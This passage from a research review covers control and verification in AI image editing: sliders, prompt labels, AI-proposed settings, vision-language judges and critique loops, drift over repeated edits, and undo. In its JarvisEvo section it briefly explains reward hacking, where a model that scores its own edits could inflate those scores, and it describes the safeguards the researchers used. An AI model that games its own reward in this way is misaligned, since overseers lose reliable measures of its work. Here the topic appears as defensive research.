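| Adjustable weight on the sentence | 0.273 | 0.199 | 0.342 |
| SliderEdit, one slider per instruction | 0.263 | 0.254 | 0.255 |
| SliderEdit, one slider for the whole prompt | 0.265 | 0.300 | 0.268 |

The sliders changed images more smoothly and kept faces closer to the original, but their strongest edits were slightly weaker. They may have preserved faces better partly because they edited less. Zarei and colleagues found a trade-off between smoothness, strength and side effects in every configuration they tried.

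The original sliders did less well in a later test. In *SliderEdit++*, Zarei, Nag and colleagues (2026), a team that overlaps with the original one, moved sliders through eight positions on 285 varied edits. Two vision-language models compared each pair of neighbouring pictures and judged which showed the edit more strongly. For SliderEdit, they chose the picture further along the slider only 62% of the time, with ties counting as failures. The best of the other existing methods reached 70%. When a slider fails this test, a person's hair might keep its colour over several positions and then change all at once.

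The original training had fixed only the two ends of the slider, so nothing ensured an even path between them. The new training picks two random positions and penalises the network if its prediction at the midpoint differs from the average of its predictions at those positions. It applies the same rule to features of the resulting picture, because an even change in the code can still look abrupt. Another penalty limits how sharply the adapter can react to a small movement of the slider. For prompts with several instructions, the training also penalises overlap between the changes that different sliders make, because moving one slider had sometimes altered another edit.

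With these changes, the judges chose the later picture 78% of the time. The overall score, which also covers how evenly the picture changes, was 0.812 for SliderEdit++, 18.5% higher than the best earlier method's 0.685. Part of this gain comes from a newer base network, since the original SliderEdit scored 0.721 when retrained on it.

Zarei and colleagues also combined a slider with a mask, so that a user can choose where an edit applies and how strong it is. During the last two of eight generation steps, the program restores the encoded source image outside the mask. They show examples of this combination but no measurements. In their study comparing sliders, people picked the smoothest and most faithful series of pictures, which doesn't show whether using a slider would have made them feel more in control.

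### Labels that link words to parts of a picture

Users may also want to know which words control which part of the picture. For *GenTune* (2025), Wang, Lee and colleagues interviewed and observed ten designers and design students who create environments for games and animation. They often have a language model expand a short idea into a long prompt. When they wanted to change one element, they couldn't find the phrase that controlled it, and after changing a phrase they weren't sure it was the right one. Selecting a region and regenerating it often gave them the wrong lighting or materials.

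GenTune helps designers match parts of a picture to labels from the prompt. A language model writes a prompt with separate parts for theme, style, content, lighting, colour and camera angle, then extracts labels such as "vintage cars" from the content part. When the designer clicks on something in the picture, a segmentation model outlines it and the program darkens its surroundings. CLIP compares this cropped image with every label and returns the five closest matches.

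The designer can then type a change or supply a reference picture. A language model rewrites only the phrase behind the chosen label, and the image model regenerates the scene from the same starting noise, which usually keeps the rest of the image similar. The designer can also regenerate only the selected region. Each round takes about 30 seconds and produces four versions.

Fifteen professional designers and five students used both GenTune and a comparison tool with chat editing and basic inpainting. Both tools displayed the full prompt. The participants had to make one global and three local changes to each of two AI-generated scenes, following client-style instructions. They rated GenTune as significantly more controllable (p = 0.003). With GenTune, they needed an average of 5.3 rounds instead of 6.8, and 9.2 minutes instead of 12.5.

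All 20 designers named label-based selection and editing as GenTune's most helpful feature, and one said the sense of control came from the label. But nine of them had taken part in the earlier interviews, so the researchers had designed the tool partly around their complaints.

The labels don't prevent unrequested changes, because rewriting the prompt regenerates the whole scene. One designer tried to replace a single blackboard with a painting and found that every blackboard changed. Another lost a building they had liked. During three days of trial use at two studios, one designer generated more than twenty pictures to add a giant robot, because each attempt changed a layout the client had already approved. That designer still estimated the job took two hours instead of eight. GenTune is much better suited to invented scenes, where small variations may not matter, than to family photographs.

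### What practitioners wanted from Atelier

*From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (October 2026) presents Atelier, an editor in which the AI proposes settings and the user adjusts them. Before building it, the researchers interviewed eight people with two to seven years of editing experience, including a photographer, an architect, a tattoo artist and a hobbyist.

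Participants usually began with an effect, such as a warmer picture or a less distracting background, and only later thought about contrast or colour curves. "I think in feelings," the hobbyist said. They liked AI for tedious work, but several returned to manual tools when they needed precision. The architect used AI for quick edits but worked by hand on final presentations.

They also wanted controls that suited the picture. A user-experience designer suggested a slider for turning day into night and a muted colour picker for skin. A visual designer wanted the tool to label a selected region with what it had recognised, such as hair or shadow, instead of showing an unlabelled mask. The hobbyist wanted such controls only alongside the familiar ones. Several people compared pictures before and after an edit or saved intermediate versions, because they expected the AI to make mistakes and wanted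 to recover from them easily.

Atelier lets the user type a goal such as "make the leaves pop". A vision-language model (Claude Opus 4.7) analyzes the picture and selects one to six groups of controls from a fixed list of ordinary editing operations. A second call to the model sets their starting values. For this request, Atelier proposes "leaf contrast" and "crisp detail". Moving the leaf contrast slider from 100 to 128 raises contrast from 20 to 49 and whites from 8 to 41, and lowers blacks from −12 to −44. The user can open the group and change any of these numbers, or apply them to the whole picture, one object or a hand-drawn region.

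Conventional software then calculates the new pixels. The model doesn't redraw the picture for these adjustments, so brightening the leaves can't change a passer-by's face. But settings like contrast can't remove a sign or add a dog. Atelier uses inpainting for those edits, which carries the usual risks. For example, one participant asked for a grass background and got a Swedish lake.

### Preference and control in the Atelier study

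Twelve practitioners, half self-rated as intermediate and half as professional, each edited two photographs, one with the AI-proposed controls and one entirely by hand. The researchers varied which method came first and which photograph it was used on. One photograph, of a boat, was too dark and cold, and the other, of a fairground sign, was too bright and warm. Participants had up to 20 minutes to correct the whole picture, adjust the main object without changing its background, and then give the picture a look of their own.

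The manual version was a strong alternative because it lacked only the AI's proposed settings. It had the same canvas, conventional controls, and AI tools for selecting objects and generating content in a region.

Afterwards, the participants compared the two versions directly:

| Question | With AI proposals | No difference | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Helped explore ideas | 8 | 4 | 0 |
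| Required less mental effort | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| More satisfied with the picture | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Trusted what the tool was doing | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Felt more in control | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Felt the picture was more their own | 1 | 7 | 4 |

All but one participant preferred the AI proposals, although six felt more in control without them. Participants also rated their control after each session on a scale of 1 to 7. The ratings averaged 5.25 with the proposals and 5.83 without them, a significant difference (p = 0.046).

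The evidence for the preference is much stronger than the evidence for the loss of control. The rating that showed a loss of control came from one of five questions about control, so the significance threshold would be 0.01 if adjusted for five tests. None of the other four differences was significant, although ease of undoing or adjusting a change came close (5.17 with the proposals and 6.00 without, p = 0.054). Participants rated how well the result reflected their intentions at 5.83 in both versions. A split of six to three could also easily arise by chance, but a split of eleven to none is very unlikely to.

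The software's logs show that people made more adjustments of their own when the AI offered proposals, averaging 26.15 a minute compared with 10.98 without them. The time they spent hardly differed. They typically used a proposal as a starting point, and accepted proposals unchanged at a mean rate of 0.35 and a median of 0.23.

The rise in adjustments could mean that people were trying more ideas or that they had more to correct. The figure may also be inflated, because the log recorded changes to individual settings and a combined slider such as leaf contrast changes several at once. Participants gave the AI version higher scores for exploration (p = 0.024) and enjoyment (p = 0.049), which suggests that at least some of the extra activity was welcome.

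In the interviews, one person was glad not to have to "search through 400 sliders". Another learned that adding orange could make water look more naturally blue. But the AI's suggestions also steered people. A professional retoucher got absorbed in them and used their brain "a little less". An art director found that even a glimpse of the AI's idea influenced their own, and wanted to be able to turn the suggestions off completely.

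The proposals sometimes failed in ways the sliders couldn't fix. One participant moved the sliders to the maximum, but the effect was still too weak. Another asked for a green boat, and the AI identified the boat but didn't turn it green.

### Why GenTune increased control and Atelier did not

The most likely explanation is that the researchers compared their tools with very different alternatives. GenTune was tested against chat and basic inpainting, which give users little control, while Atelier was tested against a full set of manual controls. Both results would make sense if people feel most in control when they set everything by hand, less when they adjust an AI's proposals and least when they can only ask for another picture.

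The tasks may also have contributed. Atelier's participants corrected exposure and colour, which experienced editors already know how to do, so letting the tool choose the settings meant giving up something familiar. GenTune's participants changed objects throughout a complex invented scene. Repainting the objects by hand would have taken far longer, so participants may have welcomed any tool that reliably found the right one.

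Atelier emphasises that users could change how an AI proposal worked but had little influence over which controls it contained, and often didn't know why the AI had chosen them. This would fit theories that tie the sense of agency to predicting a result. GenTune showed people which words belonged to the object they had clicked on. But neither study tested whether prediction explains the sense of agency, because neither compared the same tool with and without such information. GenTune also introduced its labels alongside a better way of changing the picture, and either could have raised the ratings.

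An experiment could separate these explanations by having the same people edit the same photographs in four ways: by hand, by chat, with AI-proposed settings, and with AI-proposed settings that come with a reason. If the reason restored people's sense of control, designers could keep the proposals and explain them better. Otherwise, users might need more say in which controls appear, perhaps by answering a clarifying question before the AI proposes any.

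### The case for direct manipulation and its costs

Some designers think that better prompts and smarter editors can't solve the problem. Adobe Design's *You can't describe your way to great design*, by a designer with fifteen years at the company, argues that creative work consists of many small, unplanned experiments. Someone might add a paper texture, make the picture colder, or duplicate a layer and fade it to see what happens. When users act directly on the picture or its settings, known as direct manipulation, they see the result in under a second and can use it to decide what to try next. With a prompt, they have to describe the idea, wait and evaluate the result, and they may have lost the impulse by then.

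The essay also rejects typed edits to a selected layer, because the user still has to translate a visual decision into words. It proposes that AI work in the background of a canvas, where it could prepare masks or generate options within a region in response to a gesture. Photoshop is built on direct manipulation, so Adobe has an interest in this conclusion. But the essay lists Adobe's own Firefly among the tools that produce expressive pictures users can't freely edit.

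It offers no measurements, and the experiments support it only in part. Atelier's participants felt somewhat more in control when they set everything by hand, but nearly all preferred to have the AI's help. GenTune's users felt more in control than with ordinary chat even though they still typed their changes and waited half a minute, so the feeling of control does not depend on speed alone.

More controls also take more effort and expertise to use. Adobe Design describes agencies that build their own editing systems in ComfyUI, a program where users connect separate steps for tasks such as selection, relighting and style. Some agencies need a technical specialist to make these systems repeatable, and designers take courses to learn how to build them. One designer interviewed by Wang and colleagues refused to use the program: "I'm an artist, not an engineer." Someone who only wants to remove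 a stranger from a holiday photograph has even less reason to learn it.

Atelier shows a few relevant controls and keeps the full set nearby, which may help less experienced people more. When the six intermediate participants had the AI proposals, their average mental demand fell from 4.50 to 2.50 on a seven-point scale, while it rose slightly among the six professionals, from 2.33 to 2.83. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.027), but the researchers treat it as exploratory because the groups were small and they compared many measures.

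These controls are at different stages of development. Commercial software already lets users select a region to edit, as in Photoshop's Generative Fill. Sliders for individual instructions were still experimental in May 2026, when Adobe Research's *Giving Image Editors Adjustable Control Over Editing Instructions* (2026) described SliderEdit and said it was not a current Adobe product feature. Atelier is a research prototype. GenTune has had some commercial use, since the two studios in its trial kept using it and have made more than 40 environments.

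## Studies of checking an edit after it is made

Masks, sliders and labels reduce what can go wrong in an edit, but the result still needs checking. Users know what they meant but may overlook a change, as the person who asked for a dalmatian did. A vision-language model can check every edit automatically, but it has only the typed instruction as a guide to what the user meant, and it also makes mistakes.

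### Checking a picture through words

Most people check an edit by looking at it, and it is hard to tell what they looked at. *EditScribe* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested an experimental editor of the same name for blind and low-vision people, who needed most of the information about an edit in words. The user types a request, and GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, describes the result.

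The tool can blur, remove, recolour or brighten an object, or add text to the picture. It makes most of these edits with conventional software, within the object's outline, so it is unlikely to alter a face elsewhere in the picture. Checking an edit mainly meant confirming that the tool had made the requested change to the right object.

After each edit, the user gets four kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | What GPT-4V works from | What the user learns |
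|---|---|---|
| Summary of visual changes | The pictures before and after the edit | The main differences |
| AI judgement | Both pictures, the request, and the old and new descriptions | Whether the edit succeeded, with reasons |
| Updated general description | The new picture only | How a sighted person might see the picture |
| Updated object descriptions | The new picture, with its objects outlined and numbered | The details of each object |

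The four draw on different material, so an error in one may show up as a conflict with another. The user can also ask follow-up questions and undo the edit.

Ten people tried EditScribe remotely for about two hours each. Eight were totally blind, one had some light perception and one had low vision. They practised each kind of edit, made a poster for a missing cat and prepared a photograph of a bathroom sink for social media. Five also edited their own pictures.

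All ten participants completed the practice edits. On a scale of 1 to 7, their confidence in the results averaged 6.4 for adding text and 5.3 for brightening a white dog. After the brightening edit, the new description sometimes gave the dog's colour as cream, and one participant didn't know whether cream was brighter than white.

Participants generally trusted an edit when all the feedback agreed, but they asked questions when it conflicted. After one edit, the summary described a woman as removed, while the AI judgement described her as no longer clearly identifiable. The participant asked whether the picture contained a blurred person, got the answer "yes" and concluded that the summary was wrong. Another participant, who had removed a bowl, asked whether the picture contained a bowl, a dog or a man. He already knew the answers about the dog and the man, and used them to test whether GPT-4V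 was reliable. This is a sensible check, but correct answers about the dog and the man do not guarantee a correct answer about the bowl.

Participants couldn't settle every conflict by asking questions. When one participant turned a cat's bow tie from red to blue, the new description mentioned polka dots. "I don't know if these were there," he said. He couldn't tell from the text alone whether the edit had added the dots, GPT-4V had described dots that weren't there, or the first description had left them out. In another session, after someone brightened a towel, GPT-4V's description included a new penguin, an error a sighted person could have caught at a glance.

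The wording of the feedback also affected people's trust. One participant became less sure of an edit because the feedback said only that it "appears to be successful", while another trusted the system somewhat more because its wording was confident. Participants' confidence ratings may therefore partly reflect how GPT-4V phrased its answers.

Most participants wanted a second check before posting a picture, preferably by a sighted person. Some would have used a different image-description app or text recognition, and one would have printed the picture in raised form to check it by touch. This caution makes sense because all four kinds of feedback came from the same model and could share the same mistake. The need for a second check depended on the stakes. One participant would have posted the missing-cat poster without one if it was urgent, since it showed the cat and the phone number. She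 used AI every day at work and thought most people would need only a short description of the change.

Chang and colleagues measured participants' confidence but not how often they caught a failed edit. They also gave every participant all four kinds of feedback, so the study can't show whether four kinds work better than one.

### A model that criticises the edit and tries again

*EditThinker* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters that works alongside an existing editor. After the editor carries out the user's instruction, EditThinker compares the result with the source image, writes a critique, gives two scores from 0 to 10 and rewrites the instruction. In one example, a change of background had made the street signs illegible, and a new prompt that named the streets restored them.

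The editor applies each new instruction to the source image instead of the failed edit, so damage from earlier attempts doesn't build up. The loop stops after five rounds, or earlier if

√(semantic score × quality score) ≥ 8.

The semantic score covers whether the edit follows the instruction and leaves everything else alone. The quality score covers whether the picture looks natural.

The researchers first trained EditThinker to imitate critiques and rewritten instructions from GPT-4.1. They then used reinforcement learning with two main rewards, one for scoring edits as GPT-4.1 would and one for writing an instruction that led to a better edit. The second reward matters because a model can describe a fault correctly and still suggest a fix that the editor can't carry out. Without the first reward, FLUX.1 Kontext needed an average of 3.93 attempts per request on GEdit-Bench, compared with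 2.19 with both. More accurate scoring apparently helps the model decide when to stop.

The table shows the gains on GEdit-Bench, a test of general editing scored out of 10, and on RISEBench, which tests edits with unstated consequences.

| Editor | GEdit-Bench, alone | With EditThinker | RISEBench, alone | With EditThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGen2 | 6.03 | 6.42 | 3.1% | 5.6% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 6.18 | 7.02 | 5.8% | 15.5% |
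| Qwen-Image-Edit | 7.49 | 7.73 | 8.9% | 17.8% |
| LongCat-Image-Edit | 7.81 | 8.00 | 11.9% | 22.2% |

Much of this gain may come from clearer instructions rather than from checking. When GPT-4.1 rewrote the instruction once, before any edit, FLUX.1 Kontext's score on GEdit-Bench rose from 6.18 to 6.82, a gain about three-quarters as large as the one with EditThinker. But GPT-4.1 is probably much better at writing than an 8-billion-parameter model, so this comparison may understate what checking adds.

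Trying again with an improved instruction also worked better than picking the best of many attempts. Using the judge EditScore to pick from ten edits made from the same instruction gave a score of 6.67. EditThinker scored 6.93 with a limit of two attempts and 7.16 with a limit of ten.

GPT-4.1 supplied both the examples and the rewards, so EditThinker could have learned to get high scores from GPT-4.1 specifically. To check this, Zheng and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro score the FLUX.1 Kontext edits. The GEdit-Bench score still rose, from 5.08 to 5.74. These overall scores don't measure preservation separately, so they don't show whether the loop reduced unintended changes.

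### What the loop lets through

EditThinker's stopping rule allows small unintended changes. An edit with a semantic score of only 6.4 passes if its quality score is 10, so a natural-looking picture can offset an unrequested change. GPT-4.1's instructions for producing the training examples were more explicit, allowing "minor imperfections" as long as the edit achieved the core intent. If an edit removes the sign from the brick wall but slightly alters the passer-by's face, EditThinker could detect the alteration and still accept the edit.

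A stricter rule would mean more attempts, which can make the result worse. In one failure that Zheng and colleagues show, the user wanted to replace a lawn with a beach and a tree with an umbrella. Later attempts also removed a phone booth, and the score fell from 4.33 to 3.67. Even after 16 rounds, an edit to a facial expression had obvious flaws around the eyes, and a line of Chinese text was still wrong.

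*IMAGAgent* (Shen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses three vision-language models as critics for requests that involve several edits. Each critic lists what went right and wrong and gives a score. A language model merges the lists into advice for the next attempt, and the average score determines whether the system moves on to the next edit. Different models may catch different faults, but averaging their scores can cancel this advantage. If one critic detects a changed face and gives the edit a 4 while the other two miss it and give 9, the average is still 7.3. If no attempt reaches the required score, the system keeps the best one, including its faults, and builds the next edit on it.

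In *JarvisEvo* (2025), a single model edits photographs with Adobe Lightroom's tools and scores its own edits. Training a model on its own scores can lead to a form of reward hacking, in which the model earns a higher reward by giving its edits higher scores without editing any better.

The researchers use two main safeguards. The model earns its reward for an edit by ranking it above its other attempts at the same request, so it gains nothing by raising all its scores equally. They also train it separately to match scores that people gave to edits, with a reward of approximately

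exp(−½ × (|model's score − human score| / 0.5)²).

A score that matches the human score exactly earns 1, while one that is off by one point earns 0.14. But the human scores cover beauty and following the instruction, not preservation as such, so this training may do little to help the model detect a changed face. *JarvisEvo* reports that its system preserved photographs better than Nano Banana did. Much of that difference could come from its use of Lightroom, which mostly adjusts existing pixels instead of regenerating the whole picture.

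### How well judges notice unrequested changes

The accuracy of their judges limits how well these systems work. In the Reddit comparison, OpenAI's o1 agreed with people only slightly more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.22. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) tested newer judges on 2,251 pairs of edits. Both edits in a pair were made from the same instruction, and in many pairs both came from the same editor, as they would when a system tries again. The researchers kept a pair only if five people all agreed on which edit was better.

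The test covers instruction following, visual quality and visual consistency, which means keeping everything the instruction didn't ask to change. The table shows how well some of the judges matched people's choices, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Judge | Following the instruction | Visual consistency | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
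| GPT-4.1 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| EditScore, built on Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest consistency score of all the judges tested, but that score was still far below its score for following instructions. Judges are evidently much better at checking whether the requested change was made than whether anything else changed. Some of the low scores may reflect ties, because a judge that rates each edit from 1 to 5 can give two edits the same rating. The judges date from April 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

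The results suggest a weakness in EditThinker, which the researchers built on Qwen3-VL-8B and trained to score edits as GPT-4.1 does. Training can improve a small judge considerably, as EditScore shows, but imitating GPT-4.1 wouldn't teach EditThinker to detect errors that GPT-4.1 misses.

Longer reasoning raised the average score of all six Qwen models that the researchers tested with and without it, but three of them got worse at judging consistency. Better instructions helped more. When the researchers replaced EditScore's instructions to the judge with more detailed ones they had written, Qwen3-VL-8B's consistency score on edits of single images rose from 0.12 to 0.26.

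Visual consistency in this test covers both whether the rest of the picture stayed the same and whether the edited person or object kept its identity. The researchers don't give separate scores for these, so the test doesn't show how often judges miss a changed face.

*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tests vision-language models on photographs from which an editor has removed an essential part of an object, and finds that they often report the missing part as visible. The models may be describing what such objects normally look like, in which case a model judging an edit could easily overlook that the editor had accidentally removed the handle of a cup.

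A model may contain the right information even when its answer is wrong. In one 8-billion-parameter model, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could usually tell the edited photographs from the originals, though it may have detected traces of the editing software rather than the missing part. The researchers also gave each of nine models a correct report about the part after it had answered, and every model then gave the right answer more often, by 6 to 30 percentage points. This supports the EditScribe participants who wanted another source, provided that the other source is right.

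### How a missed change becomes an approved one

A judge can deduct points only for the faults it detects in an edit. If an edit changes a passer-by's face and the judge misses the change, the edit gets the same score as one that kept the original face. The critique then doesn't mention the face, the rewritten instruction doesn't protect it, and the loop stops early because the edit appears finished.

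Even an unreliable judge is useful if the editor's mistakes vary between attempts. Suppose an editor changes the face in half of its attempts, and the judge approves every good edit but catches only 60% of the changed faces. Out of 100 attempts, it would approve 50 good edits and 20 with a changed face. If the system keeps trying until an edit passes, about 29% of the final pictures will have a changed face, instead of 50%. But if the editor changes this particular face every time, even with new instructions, every picture that passes will have the wrong face, and more attempts will only make it more likely that one passes.

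### Listing the differences

A list of differences may work better than a score because a model has to compare specific parts of the two pictures to write the list, while it can base a score on a general impression. The user, or another model, can also check each entry. And a list lets the user decide which differences matter, since they may not care about a few changed bricks but will care about a changed face.

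Researchers have started to ask judges for more than a single score. *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) requires separate true-or-false answers on whether the requested edit is correct and whether unrelated content is intact, so a beautiful result can't make up for a changed face. The judge must also give a short reason based on what is visible. For impossible requests, where the editor should leave the picture alone, the instructions count a changed facial expression as an edit. They also tell the judge to ignore small differences from compression.

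The evidence that lists work better is still indirect. In the ARRO experiments, lists of faults worked much better as a training reward than EditScore's ratings, but the two methods also differed in other ways. A model can also leave out a difference it fails to detect, or list one that doesn't exist, as happened with the penguin in EditScribe.

*VDiff-Bench* (2026) tests this skill more directly. It shows a model two images and asks the model to choose the real difference from plausible false ones, which people have checked. No second model has to mark the answer. But the task is easier than checking an edit because the right answer is already among the options, whereas a judge looking at the brick wall has to think to examine the passer-by's face.

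### Showing users what changed

For people who can see the picture, the simplest aid is to let them switch between the source image and the result, shown in the same place. A changed face should then appear to move suddenly. This method doesn't rely on a model to detect changes, so a model's mistake can't hide one, but it works only if the user looks at the right spot.

Highlighting the differences between the original and edited images would show the user where to look. But regenerating the whole image slightly alters pixels throughout it, so marking every difference would highlight most of the picture. Marking only large differences may miss a subtle change to a face.

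A display could combine these methods. The software could outline the people and objects in the picture, as EditScribe does, and list the ones that seem to have changed. Clicking on "passer-by's face" in the list would enlarge both versions of it. The user could still switch between the full pictures to look for changes missing from the list.

To test whether such a display helps, researchers would need to mix edits that have known faults, such as a slightly different face or a missing button, with edits that have none. Some people would see only the result, while others would also get the switch, the highlights or the list. The researchers should count false alarms as well as the faults people find, because a display that makes people suspicious of everything would also help them find more faults. Asking people how confident they feel, as in the EditScribe study, wouldn't be enough, since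 a reassuring list with one important omission could make them more confident and less accurate. The test should also include people's own photographs, because they know the faces in them.

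## Studies of undo, rollback and repeated edits

Conventional image editors can undo an unwanted change with one keystroke because they store either the earlier picture or the exact operation that changed it. AI editors can also offer undo, but it solves less of the problem.

### Why undo is harder with an AI editor

Undo reverses a whole step, and one step may contain both wanted and unwanted changes. If an editor removes a sign from a brick wall but also changes a passer-by's face, undo brings back both the original face and the sign. If the user notices the changed face only after three more edits, undoing the step that changed it also discards those three edits.

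The user can run the request again, but the new result may be better in one place and worse in another. *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?* (2026) found that repeated runs on the same picture usually gave similar results, but occasionally differed in an object's main colour or in structure. Reusing the same starting noise doesn't help. Jiang and colleagues got identical pictures when they reused it with Qwen-Image-Edit on the same type of graphics processor, so any fault would come back.

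When a user asks in words for an edit to be undone, the editor generates the picture again. An editor that receives only the latest picture has no copy of what it removed, so if it took out a sign, "put the sign back" produces a new one. Libman and colleagues had FLUX.2 Klein alternate between edits and instructions to undo them. According to an automatic check, both the edit and its reversal succeeded in 89% of pairs. Yet by the tenth round, the average LPIPS distance from the original picture was 0.48, higher than the 0.41 they measured when they asked for no change.

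An AI editor can damage a picture even when making reversible edits that ordinary software performs exactly. *Banana100* (2026) had Nano Banana Pro repeatedly mirror a picture, which should restore the original every second time, or rotate it by 90 degrees, which should restore it every fourth time. The picture deteriorated about as much as when the model was asked only to copy it.

Libman and colleagues also built a longer test called PasteBench. A program pastes ten objects into a photograph one at a time, and the editor blends each one into the scene. The editor then removes them in reverse order, which should bring back the original. Across 20 scenes, FLUX.2 Klein's final pictures had a PSNR of 13.7 decibels, a typical error of about 21%. With the modified autoencoder and the correction for small changes, the PSNR rose to 22.1 decibels and the error fell to about 8%. Another method, Emu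 Edit, which restores pixels that have changed only slightly, reached 21.1 decibels, but in one scene it erased a parked car from the original photograph.

The only exact way to undo an AI edit is to reload a saved copy. Software can do this easily, but it reverts the whole picture, including the changes the user wanted.

### How far pictures drift

Saved copies matter more if the picture gets worse with every edit. Jiang and colleagues ran Qwen-Image-Edit on 1,053 requests. After one call, the area outside the requested edit scored 12.1 decibels. When a program fed the outputs back in to continue the same request, averaging 3.4 calls, the score fell to 9.9 decibels, a typical error of about 32%.

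Much of this error comes from running the editor at 512 by 512 pixels. On a subset of 160 requests, images scored 12.2 decibels after one call at that size and 22.3 at 1024 by 1024. Feeding outputs back into the editor at the larger size lowered the score only to 19.3 decibels, an error of about 11%.

Drift also varies greatly between models. Zhao, Zhuo and Elhoseiny (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing*, tested editors on 100 sessions of ten edits each, six to a particular object or detail and four to the whole picture. GPT-4o judged every step. A session counts as successful only if every edit so far followed the instruction and kept the rest consistent. It counts as collapsed once two pictures in a row are visibly degraded.

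| Editor | Successful after 5 edits | Successful after 10 edits | Collapsed by edit 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 98% | 96% | 0% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 100% | 91% | 0% |
| Nano Banana | 66% | 56% | 0% |
| FireRed-Image-Edit | 57% | 15% | 61% |
| FLUX.2 Klein (base version) | 52% | 12% | 25% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 43% | 3% | 55% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 48% | 1% | 69% |

OpenAI's success rate rose from 1% with GPT-Image-1 to 96% with GPT-Image-2, so in sessions of ordinary length, severe drift now mainly affects open and older models. However, GPT-4o compared each picture with the previous one rather than the original, so it could have missed a face that changed slightly at every step. Nano Banana Pro did well in this test but still damaged pictures in the longer *Banana100* test.

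Zhao and colleagues think open editors produce worse results over repeated edits because they are trained on clean pictures but then edit their own slightly flawed outputs. They retrained three editors on pictures the editors had already copied several times. The share of successful ten-edit sessions rose from 3% to 44% for Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, from 15% to 52% for FireRed-Image-Edit and from 12% to 38% for FLUX.2 Klein.

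*ACEdit* got much weaker results with the retrained FLUX.2 Klein. After ten edits, the pictures were blurred and washed out, and a VLM judge rated their consistency with the original at 1.29 out of 5, compared with 1.08 without the retraining. *ACEdit* used a stricter test, comparing the last picture with the original. It also ran the editor at 512 pixels and enlarged the results, which may have made them look worse.

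### Starting again from the source image

Another way to avoid accumulated damage is to discard the edited picture and start again from the source. *EditAgent* (2026) compared this with repeated correction, using FLUX.2 Klein and allowing each method up to four pictures. One method kept editing its latest result, with a new prompt each time based on a vision-language model's feedback. The other made two edits from the source and, if the model accepted neither, two more from the source with a revised prompt. Five professional Photoshop editors compared the final pictures for 144 requests without knowing which method had made them. They preferred the fresh attempts in 102 cases and the repeated corrections in 28, with 14 ties.

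This is good evidence for going back to the source image when a single request has gone wrong. But after several successful edits, going back means redoing them all. The user could combine them in one instruction, but *EdiVal-Agent* (2025) found that whether this works better than making them one at a time depends on the editor. Nano Banana followed three instructions better one at a time, while Qwen-Image-Edit, which drifts more, did better with all three at once. A combined instruction also can't reproduce the user's choices along the way, since people often generate several versions at each step and choose one before continuing (*FreqEdit*, 2025).

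An editor could instead receive both the source and the latest picture. *ACEdit* tested this while training an editor to resist drift. In the main version, though, the editor being trained receives only its own latest picture and the next instruction. A second, fixed editor receives the clean source and all the instructions so far, and its predictions guide the training. This training raised FLUX.2 Klein's consistency score after ten edits from 3.03 to 3.85 out of 5, and the model followed instructions at least as well as before.

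When the trained editor was also given the source, consistency rose further, to 4.08, but its score for following instructions fell from 3.38 to 2.80 because it reversed earlier edits to match the source. A stool that the user had turned yellow in the third edit was blue again by the sixth, and a ball turned green went back to red. It is hard to tell from the two pictures alone whether a difference is drift or an earlier request. Software that also keeps a list of accepted changes would have that information.

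Even the main version can lose earlier edits. In one sequence, a request to make a hiker smile also removed the sunglasses added in a previous step.

Google's *How to prompt Gemini 2.5 Flash Image Generation for the best results* (Schmid, Kilpatrick and Fortin, 2025) recommends the more drastic step of starting a new conversation with a detailed description when a character's features drift after many edits. This may work for an invented character, but no description is detailed enough to recover a real person's face. For a family photograph, the user would need to upload the original again.

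### Undoing one change and keeping the rest

Selective undo would let a user restore the passer-by's face without bringing back the sign. The usual way to support it is with layers, transparent sheets stacked to form the picture. If each change has its own layer, the user can hide one and keep the others.

Most instruction-based editors return a single flat picture. If an edit changes a face by mistake, someone who knows conventional software can put the original picture on a layer underneath and erase the new face to reveal the old one, but only if the two pictures line up. Researchers are also training models to produce layers. *Qwen-Image-Layered* (2025) splits a flat picture into transparent layers, and reports that an earlier method often cut objects out badly or left flaws where it had filled in the background.

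Recovering layers is still imprecise. *Editing Images into Reusable Layers via Compositional Edit-Prior Distillation* (2026) tested its model on 1,171 images whose true layers were known. The recovered shapes scored 0.63 for overlap with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Restacking the layers produced an image with a structural similarity of 0.88 to the original, so splitting and reassembling a picture was enough to alter it.

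Even with perfect layers, some edits would depend on others. If a user adds a lamp and then a table, and the editor paints the lamp's glow on the table, hiding the lamp would leave the glow. *Just Undo It* (2024) found a similar difficulty in a virtual reality task where people stacked objects. Undoing one mistake didn't repair its consequences, and selective undo frustrated people more than ordinary undo and helped them recover less. The researchers attribute this to the combination of the task and their version of selective undo, not to selective undo in general.

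*HistoryPalette* (Benharrak and Pavel, 2025) studied how people use old versions when an editor generates content in selected regions. The paper describes how Photoshop's Generative Fill puts each result on a new layer that contains three alternatives. The alternatives are hard to find again in a large project, and users often lose them when they merge layers to get better results from the next generation.

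Their own tool saves every generated piece with its region and prompt, including pieces the user rejected. Clicking on a house, for example, shows the other houses generated in that spot. Users can also browse the pieces by topic or time. A separate timeline stores complete versions of the picture. Restoring a version adds it to the end of the timeline, so later versions remain available.

Three professional designers used the tool to create a house in a landscape, and eight other people played clients revising a designer's picture. One of the professionals made a path, spent ten minutes adding a tree and flowers, and then decided an earlier path was better. The designer could swap the path without losing the tree and flowers, which ordinary undo would have removed.

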